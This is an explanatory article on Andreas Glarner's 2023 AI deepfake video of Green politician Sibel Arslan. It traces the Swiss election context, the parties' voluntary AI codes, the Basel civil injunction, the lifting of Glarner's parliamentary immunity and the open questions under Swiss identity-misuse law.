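# Andreas Glarner's 2023 deepfake video of Sibel Arslan and the Swiss response

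## The video and the 2023 election campaign

On 16 October 2023, six days before Switzerland's federal elections, the right-wing politician Andreas Glarner posted a video on X and Instagram in which a left-wing colleague, Sibel Arslan, appeared to call for the expulsion of Turkish criminals and recommend voting for his side. Arslan had said neither. An agency had made the video with artificial intelligence, and Glarner posted it under the title "If Sibel Arslan were honest". It became the most discussed Swiss deepfake of the election year. The day after he posted it, a civil court in Basel ordered Glarner to delete it. In June 2025, parliament lifted his immunity so that prosecutors could act on Arslan's criminal complaint.

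A deepfake is a video, image or sound made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The word combines "deep learning", an AI method, and "fake". *Week 35*, a bulletin from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre about scams that use the faces of public figures, explains that the usual method is to train an AI on existing photos and videos of the target, then use it to manipulate a picture, film or voice to match. Members of parliament are easy targets because hours of their speeches and interviews are online.

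### The two politicians

Glarner and Arslan entered the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, on the same day in November 2015. Glarner represents the canton of Aargau for the Swiss People's Party (SVP in German). He built up a company trading in wheelchairs, crutches and other care products, and was mayor of Oberwil-Lieli, a municipality in Aargau, for eleven years.

Immigration is the SVP's central issue. In an SVP leaflet for the 2023 election, Marco Chiesa, then the party's president, complained that 80,000 more people were being crammed into a small country every year. He asked whether readers wanted a Switzerland of ten million inhabitants, with more crime, more traffic jams and classrooms without Swiss children.

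Arslan comes from a Kurdish Alevi family in Erzincan, Turkey. Her father fled to Switzerland, and she followed with her mother and brothers in 1991, aged about eleven. She became a Swiss citizen in 2004 and also holds Turkish nationality. A lawyer by training, she represents the canton of Basel-Stadt for the Greens, a left-wing party that opposes the SVP's line on migration. Her background explains why the script had her demand that Turkish criminals be thrown out. The SVP routinely makes such demands, but one would be a sensation coming from a left-wing politician who was born in Turkey and is a refugee's daughter. Most other Green politicians would have been much less useful for this purpose.

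Glarner and Arslan had already argued outside the parliament building on 22 September 2020, when Glarner pronounced her name "Arschlan" ("Arsch" is German for "arse"). This detail comes from a television viewer's complaint in a document from Ombudsstelle SRG.D (2024), the office that handles complaints about German-language public broadcasting. The account is hardly neutral, since the viewer considered it a slip of the tongue and was annoyed that a news programme had brought it up again.

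Glarner and Arslan were not, however, competing for the same seat. Swiss voters elect the National Council canton by canton, and in the 22 October election Glarner stood in Aargau and Arslan in Basel. He could not have taken her seat, so the video makes more sense as an advertisement for his own side that used her face.

### What the fake Arslan said

World Radio Switzerland, an English-language station that covered the video's removal, gives the fullest English version of what the fake Arslan says: "I want all Turkish criminals expelled, please vote for the SVP". The station adds that the real Arslan never said this.

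News reports disagree about the second half of the sentence. According to blue News' *Glarner may be investigated for fake video*, an article on the lifting of his immunity, she also makes remarks about "criminal Turks" and asks for votes for the SVP. Swissinfo's *Swiss politician loses immunity after publishing deepfake video*, which covers the same decision, reports that she called on people to vote for Glarner himself. World Radio Switzerland's report includes both versions, with the opponent voting "for him" in the opening line and the party named in a later quotation.

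The party version is probably safer because it rests on the only direct quotation and blue News agrees with it, whereas Swissinfo offers a paraphrase machine-translated from German. The clip may also have mentioned both Glarner and the party, with each newsroom reporting the part it found more striking. The difference matters somewhat because an appeal for the SVP could work on voters in every canton where the party stood, while an appeal for Glarner could work only in Aargau. The reports agree on the rest of the content, in which the fake Arslan took a hard line on foreign criminals that the real Arslan does not support.

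Swissinfo's *Swiss parliamentarian has to pay damages for fake video* dates the post to 16 October and the court's order to 17 October. The order required Glarner to delete the video and forbade him to distribute it further. If he obeyed promptly, the video was on his accounts for about a day, but that is a poor measure of its reach because other users could save and repost it. Swissinfo gives no viewing figures and does not name the software used. The press coverage that followed probably introduced the video to many people who do not follow Glarner, though they learned at the same time that it was fake.

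### Glarner's defence and Arslan's answer

World Radio Switzerland reports that Glarner defended himself by pointing out that the video carried a symbol showing that AI had generated it, and that he had called it "If Sibel Arslan was honest" (the station's translation). The label read "Mit KI erstellt" ("Made with AI"), according to Steiger (2023), *Medienstrafrecht*, a lecture that the lawyer Martin Steiger gave to media-law specialists in Zurich eight days after the post. Glarner did not use the word "satire" in the station's short report, but the title suggests satire.

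This defence answers one charge, that Glarner tried to pass the clip off as genuine footage. Someone who noticed and understood the label would not have believed that Arslan had endorsed the SVP on camera.

The label is a weaker answer to the complaint that Glarner put words in Arslan's mouth. "Made with AI" describes how a video was produced, but not whether the person on screen agreed to it or holds the views in it. The same label would be accurate if a politician used AI to dub her own speech into French, and the opinions in that speech would still be hers.

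The title was supposed to fill that gap, but the word "honest" causes a problem. Taken as a joke, the title marks the scene as imaginary, yet it also implies that the real Arslan hides what she thinks. A viewer could read both the label and the title, understand that a computer had produced the clip, and still conclude that Arslan privately wants Turkish criminals expelled and is too dishonest to admit it. For a politician with her background and her voters, that is arguably the more damaging of the two messages, and disclosure does not remove it.

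Arslan sued Glarner for violating her personality rights, which protect a person's name, image and honour under Swiss civil law, and obtained her first court order against him one day after the post. She also filed a criminal complaint.

### AI in the campaign before October

Swiss parties had spent the summer before the Arslan video working out what they wanted to do with AI, and several had tried to agree on rules.

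In June 2023, Swiss parties used AI so little that there was not much to regulate. The public broadcaster SRF asked them about this, and Swissinfo's *Swiss political parties, election campaigns and AI* summarises their answers. The Greens and the Green Liberals used ChatGPT for research. The Social Democrats and the centre-right FDP, often called the Radical-Liberals in the English-language press, had begun testing it. The Centre party and the SVP reported no use, and no party had guidelines. The committee campaigning for a new climate law had deployed an AI "voting butler" to remind people to vote in that month's referendum.

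Balthasar Glättli, the president of the Greens, then proposed that all parties voluntarily stop using AI in campaigns that attack an opponent. He said the first reactions were positive in every party except the SVP. Franz Grüter, an SVP member of parliament, objected that such a code would bind only the parties, so anyone else could go on attacking opponents as before. He also said that Switzerland should stay innovative first and think about new rules second. Grüter had a point about the limits of such a code, but the best-known case that the eventual code failed to prevent came from a politician in his own party.

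About two weeks later, the FDP became the first Swiss party to use an AI image in a poster campaign. *Federal elections 2023* (2023), a news agency report reprinted by The Swiss Times, describes the invented scene. Climate activists in orange vests sit on a city street, and an ambulance with blue lights stands at the front of the blocked traffic. The FDP wanted to denounce what it called the activists' "destructive actions", and it printed a note on the posters that AI had generated the picture.

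This poster shows why the parties found it so hard to agree on a rule. It was openly labelled and attributed no invented words to anyone, but it was an attack that relied on a made-up emergency for its force. People who care mainly about disclosure will find that acceptable, while those who worry about invented evidence against opponents will object even if the label is prominent.

By September 2023, the advertising company Enigma had built a tool that produced whole communication concepts in seconds. *NZZ am Sonntag* (2023), a University of Lucerne notice about a newspaper article of 16 September, reports that politicians were entering the autumn campaign with machine-generated material. The Lucerne ethicist Peter Kirchschläger, who contributed to the article, considered this unregulated use a threat to democracy.

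### The code that the SVP did not sign

The parties settled their positions that same month, and they ended up in three camps.

On 25 September, the Greens, the Green Liberals, the Social Democrats, the Centre and the small Protestant party EVP announced a joint declaration, the *KI-Kodex* (2023). Their presidents, including Glättli, signed it. The parties promised to declare when they use AI to make campaign sounds and images, and not to use AI-generated sounds or images for negative campaigns. The declaration applies to the national parties, whose head offices undertook only to bring it to the attention of cantonal sections and candidates. It has no provision for monitoring or penalties.

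Two weeks earlier, on 11 September, the FDP's board had adopted a separate commitment, *Einsatz der Künstlichen Intelligenz in der politischen Kommunikation* (2023). Most of it matches the five-party code almost word for word, including the promise to declare AI, which suggests that both came from a common draft. The second promise differs. Instead of banning AI in negative campaigns, the FDP promised not to use AI content with the intention of deceiving the public by attributing false facts or statements to people from other parties. It considered the wider ban "absurd" because a campaign can get identical effects with Photoshop, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss political parties agree to limit use of AI ahead of elections*. The FDP's own poster complies with its commitment but would probably have broken the five-party code if an attack on climate activists counts as negative campaigning,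 a term the five parties left undefined.

The SVP made no commitment. Its general secretary, Peter Keller, told SRF that the boundaries of a negative campaign are blurred, and that anyone who uses AI crudely gets caught and faces the consequences. The party also asked who would do the monitoring (The Swiss Times, *Rules for Interacting with Artificial Intelligence by Political Parties*, 2023). These are fair criticisms of the text, since the FDP shared the first and there is no monitor.

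Glarner posted his video exactly three weeks after the five parties announced their code. It is worth running the video through the two sets of rules, even though he was bound by neither:

| Commitment | Would the Arslan video have complied? |
|---|---|
| Declare the use of AI (five-party code and FDP) | Yes, going by the label |
| No AI content in negative campaigns (five-party code) | No |
| No AI content meant to deceive the public by attributing false statements to political actors (FDP) | Depends on whether Glarner meant to deceive |

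The video satisfies the rule that every party except the SVP accepted. Only the five parties' broader ban clearly covers it, and the FDP and the SVP both rejected that ban as unworkable. The video contains a false statement, as the FDP's wording requires, but a violation would also depend on intention, and Glarner would have cited his label and title as proof that he had none.

Keller's prediction that crude users get caught fits the case awkwardly, since Glarner published the video under his own name with a label on it. Nor did voters visibly punish his party. In the election of 22 October, the SVP won 27.93% of the vote and gained nine seats in the National Council, the third-best result in its history according to the UDC's *Rapport annuel 2023* (UDC is the party's French name). There is no good reason to attribute any of this to the clip, which was under a deletion order after one day.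 Arslan and Glarner both kept their seats.

The voluntary codes had no campaign law behind them either, because Switzerland has no specific statute on election campaigns, according to *Rules for election campaigns and popular votes* on ch.ch, the authorities' information site. Political advertising is illegal on radio and television but legal in other media, including social networks. Arslan therefore had to rely on the general law that protects anyone's name and image, and a judge in Basel was prepared to act before hearing from Glarner.

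## The Basel civil case, October 2023 to January 2024

On 17 October 2023, the day after the video appeared, the civil court of Basel-Stadt ordered Glarner, at Arslan's request, to delete it and stop sharing it. She did not need parliament's permission, because parliamentary immunity does not block civil suits. Glarner did not defend himself. On 20 November the court confirmed its order and charged him CHF 3,842.50, and the decision became binding. The case became public in early January 2024, when the Tamedia newspapers first reported it and the news agency Keystone-SDA obtained the decision, according to Swissinfo.

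### The right Arslan relied on

Article 28 of the Swiss Civil Code lets people sue anyone who takes part in an unlawful attack on their personality. The Code does not define "personality". *La protection de la personnalité dans le débat populaire* (Cruz, 2024), a Geneva law thesis on political campaigns, lists honour, private life, image and voice among the things the term covers. The protection extends to doctored pictures as long as people can recognise the person in them.

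Criminal law protects only the part of a person's honour that concerns their reputation for decency, while civil law also protects their professional and political standing. This helped Arslan, because asking people to vote SVP is not dishonourable in itself, but it would seriously damage a Green politician's standing if people believed she had done it.

The claimant has to prove the infringement. The law then presumes that it was unlawful unless the other side proves a justification: the victim's consent, a legal provision that permits the act, or an overriding private or public interest. Good faith is not a defence. Legal scholars whom Cruz cites hold that making a deepfake of someone always infringes their personality, so only the justification can be disputed. Glarner had neither consent nor a statute that permitted the video, so he would have needed to prove an overriding interest, which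 a judge would have weighed against Arslan's interests. In his favour, politicians have to tolerate more than private citizens do, and courts may allow more during an election campaign.

### Why the judge could act within a day

A full trial would have ended long after the election. Swiss law provides interim measures for such cases under Article 261 of the Civil Procedure Code. The applicant must show "credibly", a lower standard than full proof, that someone has violated or is about to violate a right, and that this threatens harm that is "not easily reparable" (translation from Lawbrary's *Swiss Civil Procedure Code*).

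The court normally hears the other side before ruling, but Article 265 makes an exception for "special urgency", in particular where a warning might frustrate the measure. The judge can then issue a super-provisional order, which takes effect before the defendant has been heard. The court must at the same time call a hearing or set a deadline for written comments, and then decide again. Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025), a lawyers' guide that covers the same procedure, puts the usual wait for such an order at a few days and sometimes hours, so the Basel order was fast, but not exceptionally so.

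The press reports do not give the judge's reasons, but most of them probably concerned timing. Swiss voters receive their ballot papers three to four weeks before polling day, and Cruz notes that postal voters have to send them off three or four days ahead, which meant 18 or 19 October for the election on the 22nd. If the judge had given Glarner even two days to comment, the video could have stayed up until many of the remaining postal voters had voted.

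A Swiss court had already acted against an SVP politician's video that autumn. In September 2023, an SVP politician accused a Social Democratic member of the Yverdon-les-Bains city government of deception and fraud on TikTok, and a court in the canton of Vaud ordered the video's removal as an interim measure. It was an ordinary video in which the politician made the accusations himself. Courts could already use interim measures in this sort of dispute, and the deepfake did not require a new legal tool.

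Judges do not grant these orders automatically. The Obergericht's *Entscheid vom 9. April 2026* (2026), a decision of Aargau's high court, concerns a man who wanted two online videos removed because they used a conversation recorded without his consent. It records the same procedure in full, though it does not concern deepfakes or satire. A district judge in Baden refused his first urgent request. Three days later she granted a renewed request for one video and refused it for the other.

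### What the November decision settled

Keystone-SDA's report describes a binding decision against Glarner. In its 2025 coverage of the criminal case, blue News first wrote that the Basel court had convicted him in 2023 of violating Arslan's personality rights. It then withdrew the statement and said the court had issued a super-provisional injunction. The two outlets seem to differ on whether the court issued a final judgment or only an emergency order.

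Most of the conflict disappears when the two dates are treated separately. The correction describes the order of 17 October but omits the decision of 20 November, when the court returned to the matter five weeks later. The correction is right that there was no conviction, but that term belongs to criminal law, and this was a civil case.

The court's November decision was most likely still an interim one. The Aargau case shows the usual order of events. The urgent order came in July 2025 and the interim decision in October, and the judge then gave the applicant three months to bring a full lawsuit, or the measures would lapse. Basel's November decision looks like the second of these steps. It confirmed the urgent order, as a court does under Article 265 if the defendant's answer or silence gives it no reason to change its mind. Keystone-SDA, which had the document, mentions neither a permanent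 ban nor a formal finding that Glarner had broken the law.

A decision described as "binding" can still be provisional. According to the Obergericht, a party can appeal against an interim decision, and if nobody does, the decision becomes final. The defendant then has to obey it, but the underlying question stays open for a trial.

Keystone-SDA writes that Arslan "sued for violation of her personal rights", which could instead describe a full lawsuit that Glarner did not contest. Five weeks would be very quick for a full lawsuit but is ordinary for interim measures. The wording of the decision would show which it was, but the news reports do not quote it. They also do not mention whether Arslan had to bring a full lawsuit afterwards, or did, though she had little reason to once the election was over and the video was gone.

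It is therefore safe to say that a court banned the video and confirmed the ban, but not that it found, after a trial, that Glarner had violated Arslan's rights. Cruz reads his failure to object as tacit confirmation that he had, which seems too strong. A politician who has already gained publicity may prefer paying a bill of under CHF 4,000 to paying a lawyer and facing more headlines, whatever he thinks of his chances.

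### Neither damages nor a fine

Of the CHF 3,842.50, CHF 1,500 went towards the costs of the proceedings and CHF 2,342.50 went to Arslan towards her legal fees. Swissinfo nevertheless used the word "damages" in its headline, and blue News wrote that Glarner had to pay "a fine", wording that remained in the article after it was corrected.

The money in the Basel breakdown covered part or all of what Arslan had spent on getting the video taken down. None of it compensated her for the video itself. Under Swiss law, damages and compensation for moral harm are separate claims from a demand to take a video down, and loss of reputation does not count as damage in the legal sense. A court can order a payment at the interim stage only where a statute provides for it, under Article 262 in droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Civil Procedure Code* (2008).

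The CHF 1,500 went to the state as a charge for using the court, not as a fine, which is a punishment. In the Aargau case, the district judge set a fee of the same amount and split it equally between the man who had complained and the man who had posted the videos, although the complainant was not being punished. Glarner could have been fined in the Basel case if he had defied the order, since disobeying an official order can be a separate offence, but no report suggests that he did.

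The Swiss press mostly got this right at the time. The OECD's AI incident database page *SVP MP Andreas Glarner ordered to pay after deepfake video* (2024) lists seven Swiss headlines from 5 January 2024. Five of them, including the one from blue News's own site, say Glarner must pay Arslan's lawyer or legal costs, and the other two say only that he must pay. None mentions damages. The page's AI-generated summary does, and it adds that the court "ruled he violated her personality rights". Swissinfo's article was a machine translation. The mistake may well have been introduced when the story was put into English, where it gives the impression that a Swiss court awarded about CHF 4,000 in damages for a political deepfake.

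### The satire defence and the Scholz video

Because Glarner did not appear, the court did not have to rule on the defence he had given the press, that the clip had an AI label and a title that showed it was fake. A court in Berlin considered a similar argument three months later.

The Centre for Political Beauty, a German group of activist artists, had published a video in which Chancellor Olaf Scholz appeared to discuss banning the far-right party AfD and to ask citizens to submit evidence through a website. The footage came from a real speech, and the voice was an AI imitation. When the government objected, the group deleted the video and uploaded another version, which left out the federal eagle, opened with the words "Politische Schönheit Originals" (Political Beauty Originals) and had background music. The court granted the government's request for an urgent injunction on 13 February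 2024.

*Berlin District Court grants injunction against distribution of deepfake video* (Engleitner, 2024) reports that the judges held that viewers must be able to recognise satire as satire. They found that the group's name, the music and the out-of-sync lip movements did not dispel the impression of an official address. The court did not decide whether the videos were art, because it considered that the government's right to its name would prevail either way.

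The facts favoured Glarner more than the Berlin artists. His label, "Made with AI", was plain, whereas viewers had to work out what "Political Beauty Originals" meant. His title was a conditional sentence. A Green politician campaigning for the SVP was also less plausible than a chancellor giving a solemn address about threats to democracy, so anyone who knew Arslan would have been suspicious. However, Cruz notes that the clip lasted 15 seconds and that the label was in the bottom left corner. Many people scrolling past would not have known who Arslan was. On the separate question of whether the video unlawfully influenced the election, Cruz thought that the label made it hard to call the clip seriously misleading.

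Glarner would not necessarily have won even if viewers had recognised the video as satire. The Berlin judges were protecting the government's name and public trust in its announcements, whereas Arslan was protecting her own face, voice and honour. Swiss law treats the use of a person's face or voice without consent as an infringement, whether or not it fools anyone. Recognisable satire is easier to justify, but the interests in favour of it must still outweigh those of the person shown. Glarner would have had to explain why his criticism of Arslan needed her face and voice when he could have made it in his own words. He could reasonably have answered that caricature has always used its targets' faces. Arslan probably still had the stronger case, though by less than her uncontested win suggests. The Berlin ruling would not have bound a Swiss judge, and it was an interim decision made on limited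 evidence.

### What the order could not reach

The reported order applied only to Glarner, so Arslan could not use it against strangers who had already saved a copy of the video. According to *Deepfakes* (2024), a University of Zurich study, an agency had made the video for Glarner, but the reports mention no order against the agency.

Arslan could in principle have pursued others, since Article 28 covers everyone who plays a part in spreading an infringement. She would have had to identify them and sue the right ones. The man in the Aargau case sued both the person who had posted the videos and the video platform's American company. The district judge found that a different company in the same group ran the service in Switzerland, and that it was too late to add that company to the case. The man got an order against the poster but had to pay the American company CHF 1,948.50 for its legal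 costs.

Victims can also complain directly to the platform, but Steiger (2026), in *Opfer in Strafverfahren*, a talk to lawyers who represent crime victims, warned that many platforms reject complaints or never answer, and that even a successful complaint can take days. He described super-provisional orders as expensive and fairly quick, depending on the court, but hard to enforce. Arslan's case was easier than most victims' because her opponent was a member of parliament who had posted under his own name and lived in Switzerland.

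The order also came too late for anyone who had watched the video on the first day. Swiss law allows a victim to request a published correction as well as a deletion, but no report mentions a correction in this case. Someone who saw the video on 16 October, believed it and missed the news coverage would have noticed, at most, that it was gone.

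## Parliamentary immunity and the criminal case, 2023 to 2026

Arslan filed a criminal complaint because the Basel court could stop the video but could not punish Glarner for making her appear to say things she had never said. The complaint accused him of identity misuse, among other things. Identity misuse had been an offence for only about six weeks when he posted the video, so prosecutors had no settled case law to follow. They also needed parliament's permission, because Glarner was a member of the National Council.

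### The offence, element by element

Article 179decies of the Swiss Criminal Code applies to anyone who uses another person's identity without consent, in order to harm that person or to gain an unlawful advantage for themselves or someone else. The penalty is up to one year in prison or a monetary penalty. Prosecutors can act only if the victim files a complaint.

The government opposed the provision in 2014, arguing that existing offences such as defamation, hacking and coercion left no gap, but both chambers of parliament clearly disagreed. Steiger recounted this history in his lecture of 24 October 2023, where he also explained the elements of the offence and applied them to Glarner.

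The identity has to belong to a real, living person. The government's explanatory report on the new law lists a person's name, origin, picture and professional position among the features that make up an identity. Steiger wondered whether a mixture of real and invented features would be enough, such as a real photo under a false name. That question does not arise here, because the video showed Arslan's face, the title gave her name, and only the opinions were invented.

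The next element, "use", is more open to dispute. Steiger explained it as passing oneself off as someone else, and his examples were phone scammers who pretend to be a grandchild and people who open social media profiles or order goods in another person's name. In all of these the offender hides behind the victim's identity. Glarner posted from his own accounts, and nobody could have thought that Arslan had uploaded the clip. But the article requires only "use", in any medium, and the government expressly worried in its report about how easy it had become to make statements in someone else's name on social media. The fake Arslan's appeal fits that description well. Steiger considered the element met, and he is probably right.

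Glarner cannot rely on consent as a justification, because Arslan gave none. Steiger left open whether an offender could rely on other justifications, including protecting legitimate interests. Glarner might argue that criticising an opponent before an election is such an interest.

The last element is intent to cause harm or gain an unlawful advantage. The harm or advantage need not be financial, but it has to be reasonably serious. Steiger thought that intending to damage someone's reputation or cause them massive annoyance could suffice. The offender need only accept the harm as a possible result. The harm does not have to happen, and nobody has to notice the misuse. In Glarner's case, harm looks easier to prove than unlawful advantage, because the risk to Arslan's reputation is obvious. Winning votes is the lawful purpose of any campaign, so prosecutors would have to show that the method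 made the gain unlawful.

### Steiger's verdict and the joke exclusion

Steiger concluded that the video met every element of the offence and called the label "Made with AI" irrelevant. He does not explain why in his slides, but the reason may be that the article, as worded, requires a lack of consent and does not require that viewers be deceived.

The label could still help Glarner argue that he lacked the intent required for the offence. According to the government's explanatory report, which Steiger quoted in the same lecture, someone who uses an identity purely out of high spirits or as a joke does not commit the offence. Glarner's defence relied on the label and the title, which is consistent with this argument.

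The scope of the exclusion is unclear. It may merely restate the intent requirement, since a person who is only joking does not mean to harm anyone. On this reading, it would not protect a joke that was also meant to hurt, as political jokes about opponents usually are to some degree. The video asked for votes six days before an election, so it is hard to believe that it was made purely in high spirits. A broader reading would exempt anything that viewers can recognise as satire. Prosecutors would then have to consider the label and the title, and Steiger's one-word dismissal of the label would be too quick.

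A more basic question is whether the article is precise enough for people to know in advance what it forbids, as criminal law must be. Steiger raised this question, adding that it often comes up with new offences. The doubts about "use" and about jokes illustrate the problem. A court might respond by reading the article narrowly, which would favour Glarner.

Steiger also questioned whether a complaint was worth the effort, since it would bring a political opponent even more media attention, but Arslan evidently decided that it was.

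### How relative immunity works

The Swiss Parliament's *Die Immunität der Mitglieder der obersten Bundesbehörden* (2023) distinguishes two main kinds of protection for members of parliament. Absolute immunity covers what they say in the chambers and in parliamentary bodies such as committees. Nobody can prosecute or sue them for it, and parliament cannot lift the protection. If Glarner had attacked Arslan in a speech to the National Council, she would have had no legal remedy.

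Relative immunity covers other acts directly connected with a member's office. It blocks criminal prosecution but not civil claims such as Arslan's in Basel. It exists to keep parliament working, not to benefit the member, so Glarner could not have waived it to clear his name.

Two committees decide on requests to lift it: the Immunity Committee of the National Council, which has nine members according to the Swiss Parliament, and the Legal Affairs Committee of the Council of States. The committee from the accused member's own chamber goes first. Each hears the member in person, without a lawyer, and then takes two decisions:

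1. Does the act have a direct connection with the member's office? If not, the committee does not consider the request any further. This sounds like a win for the politician but is the opposite, since prosecutors then need no permission.
2. If there is a connection, should the committee lift the immunity? It looks at whether an offence seems to have taken place, and weighs the public interest in prosecution against the public interest in members doing their work undisturbed.

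Both committees must agree to lift immunity. If they disagree, the request goes back, and a second refusal by one committee is final. The committees do not decide whether the member is guilty.

Parliament used to lift immunity very rarely. Between 1980 and 2011, when the full chambers still made these decisions, they dealt with 44 requests and lifted immunity once, in 1989, for a former member of the government. A 2011 reform narrowed the protection by requiring a *direct* connection with the office, where any connection had previously been enough.

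### The two votes of 2025

The public prosecutor's office of Muri-Bremgarten, in Glarner's home canton of Aargau, sent its request to parliament on 20 February 2025, sixteen months after the video. It announced the request in March. According to the Swiss Parliament (2025), the office suspected Glarner of identity misuse and offences against honour. Both offences can apply to the same video, because a defamation conviction would not necessarily cover the misuse of a person's identity.

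The honour charge looks weaker, since criminal law does not cover damage to Arslan's political standing. The title may be a better basis for the charge than the speech, because it implies that the real Arslan is dishonest.

On 2 May 2025, the National Council's committee voted 5 to 4 to lift Glarner's immunity. The Council of States committee agreed on 27 June by 8 votes to 2, which made the decision final. blue News reports that the majorities gave more weight to the interest in prosecution than to freedom of expression in an election campaign, and that neither committee had dealt with such a video before. If one member of the May majority had voted against lifting immunity, and done so again in a second round, the case would have ended regardless of the Council of States committee's position.

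Daniel Jositsch, the Social Democrat who chaired the Council of States committee, explained its decision to the press. He saw a link with Glarner's political activity, which is why the immunity applied in the first place, but said the case went further than a caricature or an attack on a television programme. According to Swissinfo, he also said the committee doubted Glarner would be convicted.

Given that last remark, the committees' own guidelines seem to call for the opposite result. Under the Swiss Parliament's *Handlungsgrundsätze der Immunitätskommission des Nationalrates und der Kommission für Rechtsfragen des Ständerates* (2012), the committees should not lift immunity if a preliminary look leaves it doubtful that the conduct is criminal. Eight of ten members nevertheless voted to lift it.

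They may have thought that a labelled deepfake can amount to identity misuse but still expected an acquittal, for example because intent is hard to prove. The National Council's committee had also described the test more loosely in another case a few months earlier, writing that there was no reason to lift immunity if criminal liability could *very probably be ruled out*. Under that test, ordinary doubt about liability would not be enough to keep immunity in place. Or the members may just have wanted a court to work out what a new offence means, though Jositsch's reported remarks do not go that far. The vote is poor evidence that Glarner committed an offence, since the people who cast it expected him to be acquitted.

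### Why other cases ended differently

Swiss politicians' campaign material and social media posts led to several other immunity requests around this time. Comparing them helps show what the committees were deciding, but the results are easy to misread because a politician can lose protection at either step.

| Case | Direct connection with the office? | Immunity lifted? |
|---|---|---|
| SVP campaign "New normality?" (Chiesa and Keller, 2024) | Yes | No |
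| Glarner's post about Islam (2024) | No, according to the National Council's committee | Nothing to lift |
| Glarner's deepfake of Arslan (2025) | Yes | Yes |
| Wermuth's post about an influencer (2026) | Yes, by implication | No, according to the National Council's committee |

Glarner's other case concerned a post asking whether it was time to stop a religion whose members, he wrote, backed up their demands with bombings and attacks on innocent people. The post ended with the hashtag "#stoppislam". Prosecutors in Bern suspected discrimination and incitement to hatred, which carries up to three years in prison. Glarner told the National Council's committee that he had written the post after a suspected Islamist attack in a German city, that it was part of his political work, and that he had been warning of a general danger, not attacking individuals.

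On 18 November 2024 the committee voted 5 to 4 not to consider the request. Its reasons are in the Swiss Parliament's *Immunität von Nationalrat Andreas Glarner. Gesuch um Aufhebung* (2024). The majority did not want members of parliament to have a general privilege over private citizens on platforms where anyone can reach the public. It held that for immunity to apply, a post had to refer clearly to business before parliament or contain concrete proposals for legislation, and that Glarner's was too sweeping to do either. The minority thought that politicians always comment on matters of public concern as members of parliament, since the public sees them that way. The Council of States committee still had to rule on the request before prosecutors could proceed.

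It is hard to see how the deepfake passed this test six months later. The fake Arslan called for expulsions and for votes but mentioned no bill, and "expel all Turkish criminals" is more a slogan than a legislative proposal. The Islam post was arguably closer to ordinary political debate. Perhaps the committee found the connection in the election campaign, or in the target being a fellow member. Jositsch's phrase, a "link" with political activity, sounds looser than the majority's standard of November 2024. The practical difference for Glarner was small, because prosecutors can proceed either if the immunity never applied or if the committees lift it.

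The more instructive comparison is the SVP's campaign for the same 2023 election, which denounced crimes by asylum seekers in posters and advertisements under the slogan "New normality?". Bernese prosecutors wanted to investigate Marco Chiesa, then the party's president, and its general secretary Peter Keller on suspicion of breaking the anti-discrimination law. Both committees refused to lift the two politicians' immunity. The National Council committee voted 6 to 3 on Chiesa and 6 to 2, with one abstention, on Keller, according to blue News' *No immunity protection for SVP National Councillor Glarner after tweet* (2024). The committee considered the campaign part of the free debate that people have to tolerate in a democratic election.

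So the same committee protected one piece of SVP campaigning and not another. A plausible explanation is that the deepfake had an identifiable victim, Arslan, while the "New normality?" campaign attacked a group. Under the guidelines, the committees should consider a victim's interest in effective protection. The seriousness of the offence cannot explain the difference, because the maximum sentence under the anti-discrimination law is three times that for identity misuse.

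The case of Cédric Wermuth, co-president of the Social Democrats, complicates this explanation. He had linked an influencer to right-wing extremists in a post, and in October 2026 the National Council's committee shielded him from prosecution (Leuenberger 2026, *Wegen Neonazi-Post*). Under the two-step procedure, the committee must have accepted a connection with his office and then declined to lift his immunity. The influencer was also an identifiable person, so having a named target is evidently not enough to lose protection. Glarner's video differs from both protected cases in that he put his accusations into Arslan's mouth, whereas Wermuth and the SVP made theirs in their own words. That difference fits Jositsch's comment about caricature, but this explanation is an inference from the outcomes, and a committee that twice split 5 to 4 over Glarner may not have had one consistent theory.

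### The investigation since June 2025

The decision of 27 June 2025 allowed the Muri-Bremgarten prosecutors to open an investigation, but it did not open one or charge Glarner. blue News wrote in its summary that he "is under criminal investigation" for "identity fraud", although it correctly said in the main text that he *may* now be investigated. "Fraud" is also the wrong word, because Swiss fraud law protects property, and nobody has accused Glarner of taking Arslan's money.

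No report of what the prosecutors did next had turned up by December 2026. There is no known penalty order (a conviction that a prosecutor issues without a trial), charge, acquittal or decision to close the case. The case therefore leaves open whether a labelled political deepfake counts as identity misuse under Article 179decies.

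## Swiss rules and proposals on election deepfakes, 2024 to 2026

Switzerland had no law written for political deepfakes when Glarner posted his video, and it still had none three years later. The National Council voted down a proposal for one in May 2025. The government has been working on two broader laws, one on AI and one on large online platforms, but neither is likely to be in force by the federal elections of October 2027. Parliament has moved faster on sexual deepfakes, which raise fewer questions about free speech.

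### What existing law leaves uncovered

Existing law served Arslan fairly well because she was the person shown and knew whom to sue. Other cases would be harder.

Voters misled by a deepfake have no legal claim of their own. Personality rights belong to the person shown, and prosecutors can pursue identity misuse only if that person complains. A politician has little reason to object to a flattering deepfake, although it may mislead as many people as a damaging one. If a campaign fakes a riot with invented rioters, there may be nobody who can go to court.

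Anonymous posters are another problem, because a civil court needs a defendant. *Cyber sex offenses* (Walder, 2026) quotes the cybercrime lawyer Sarah Schläppi, who advises victims to file a criminal complaint within the three-month deadline, even against unknown persons. Schläppi was discussing a German television presenter's allegations about fake profiles and pornographic deepfakes. She applied the offence of identity misuse to the profiles and considered defamation and pornography law for the videos. If prosecutors make the same distinction, identity misuse may cover less of a case like Arslan's than Steiger thought.

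Swiss law gives platforms few specific duties. It does not generally require them to offer an easy way to report unlawful content, according to the Federal Office of Communications' (BAKOM) commentary on the draft platform law, *Vorentwurf des Bundesgesetzes über Kommunikationsplattformen und Suchmaschinen (VE-KomPG)* (2025). Swiss hosting companies offer one as an industry standard, and a court can order a platform to remove content that violates personality rights. But a victim who wants a quick answer from a foreign company depends largely on that company's own rules.

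### The TA-SWISS study of 2024

TA-SWISS, the Swiss foundation for technology assessment, published a broad study of deepfakes in 2024, while Arslan's criminal complaint was pending. *Deepfakes und manipulierte Realitäten* (Karaboga, Frei and colleagues, 2024) reviews the technology and the research on it, and examines how people in Switzerland perceive deepfakes. It also covers the possible effects on journalism, law, politics and business, with recommendations for each. The study concludes that deepfakes will probably become a permanent part of everyday life, according to *A new study discusses the opportunities and risks of deepfakes*, a summary by Fraunhofer ISI, the German institute that conducted the research.

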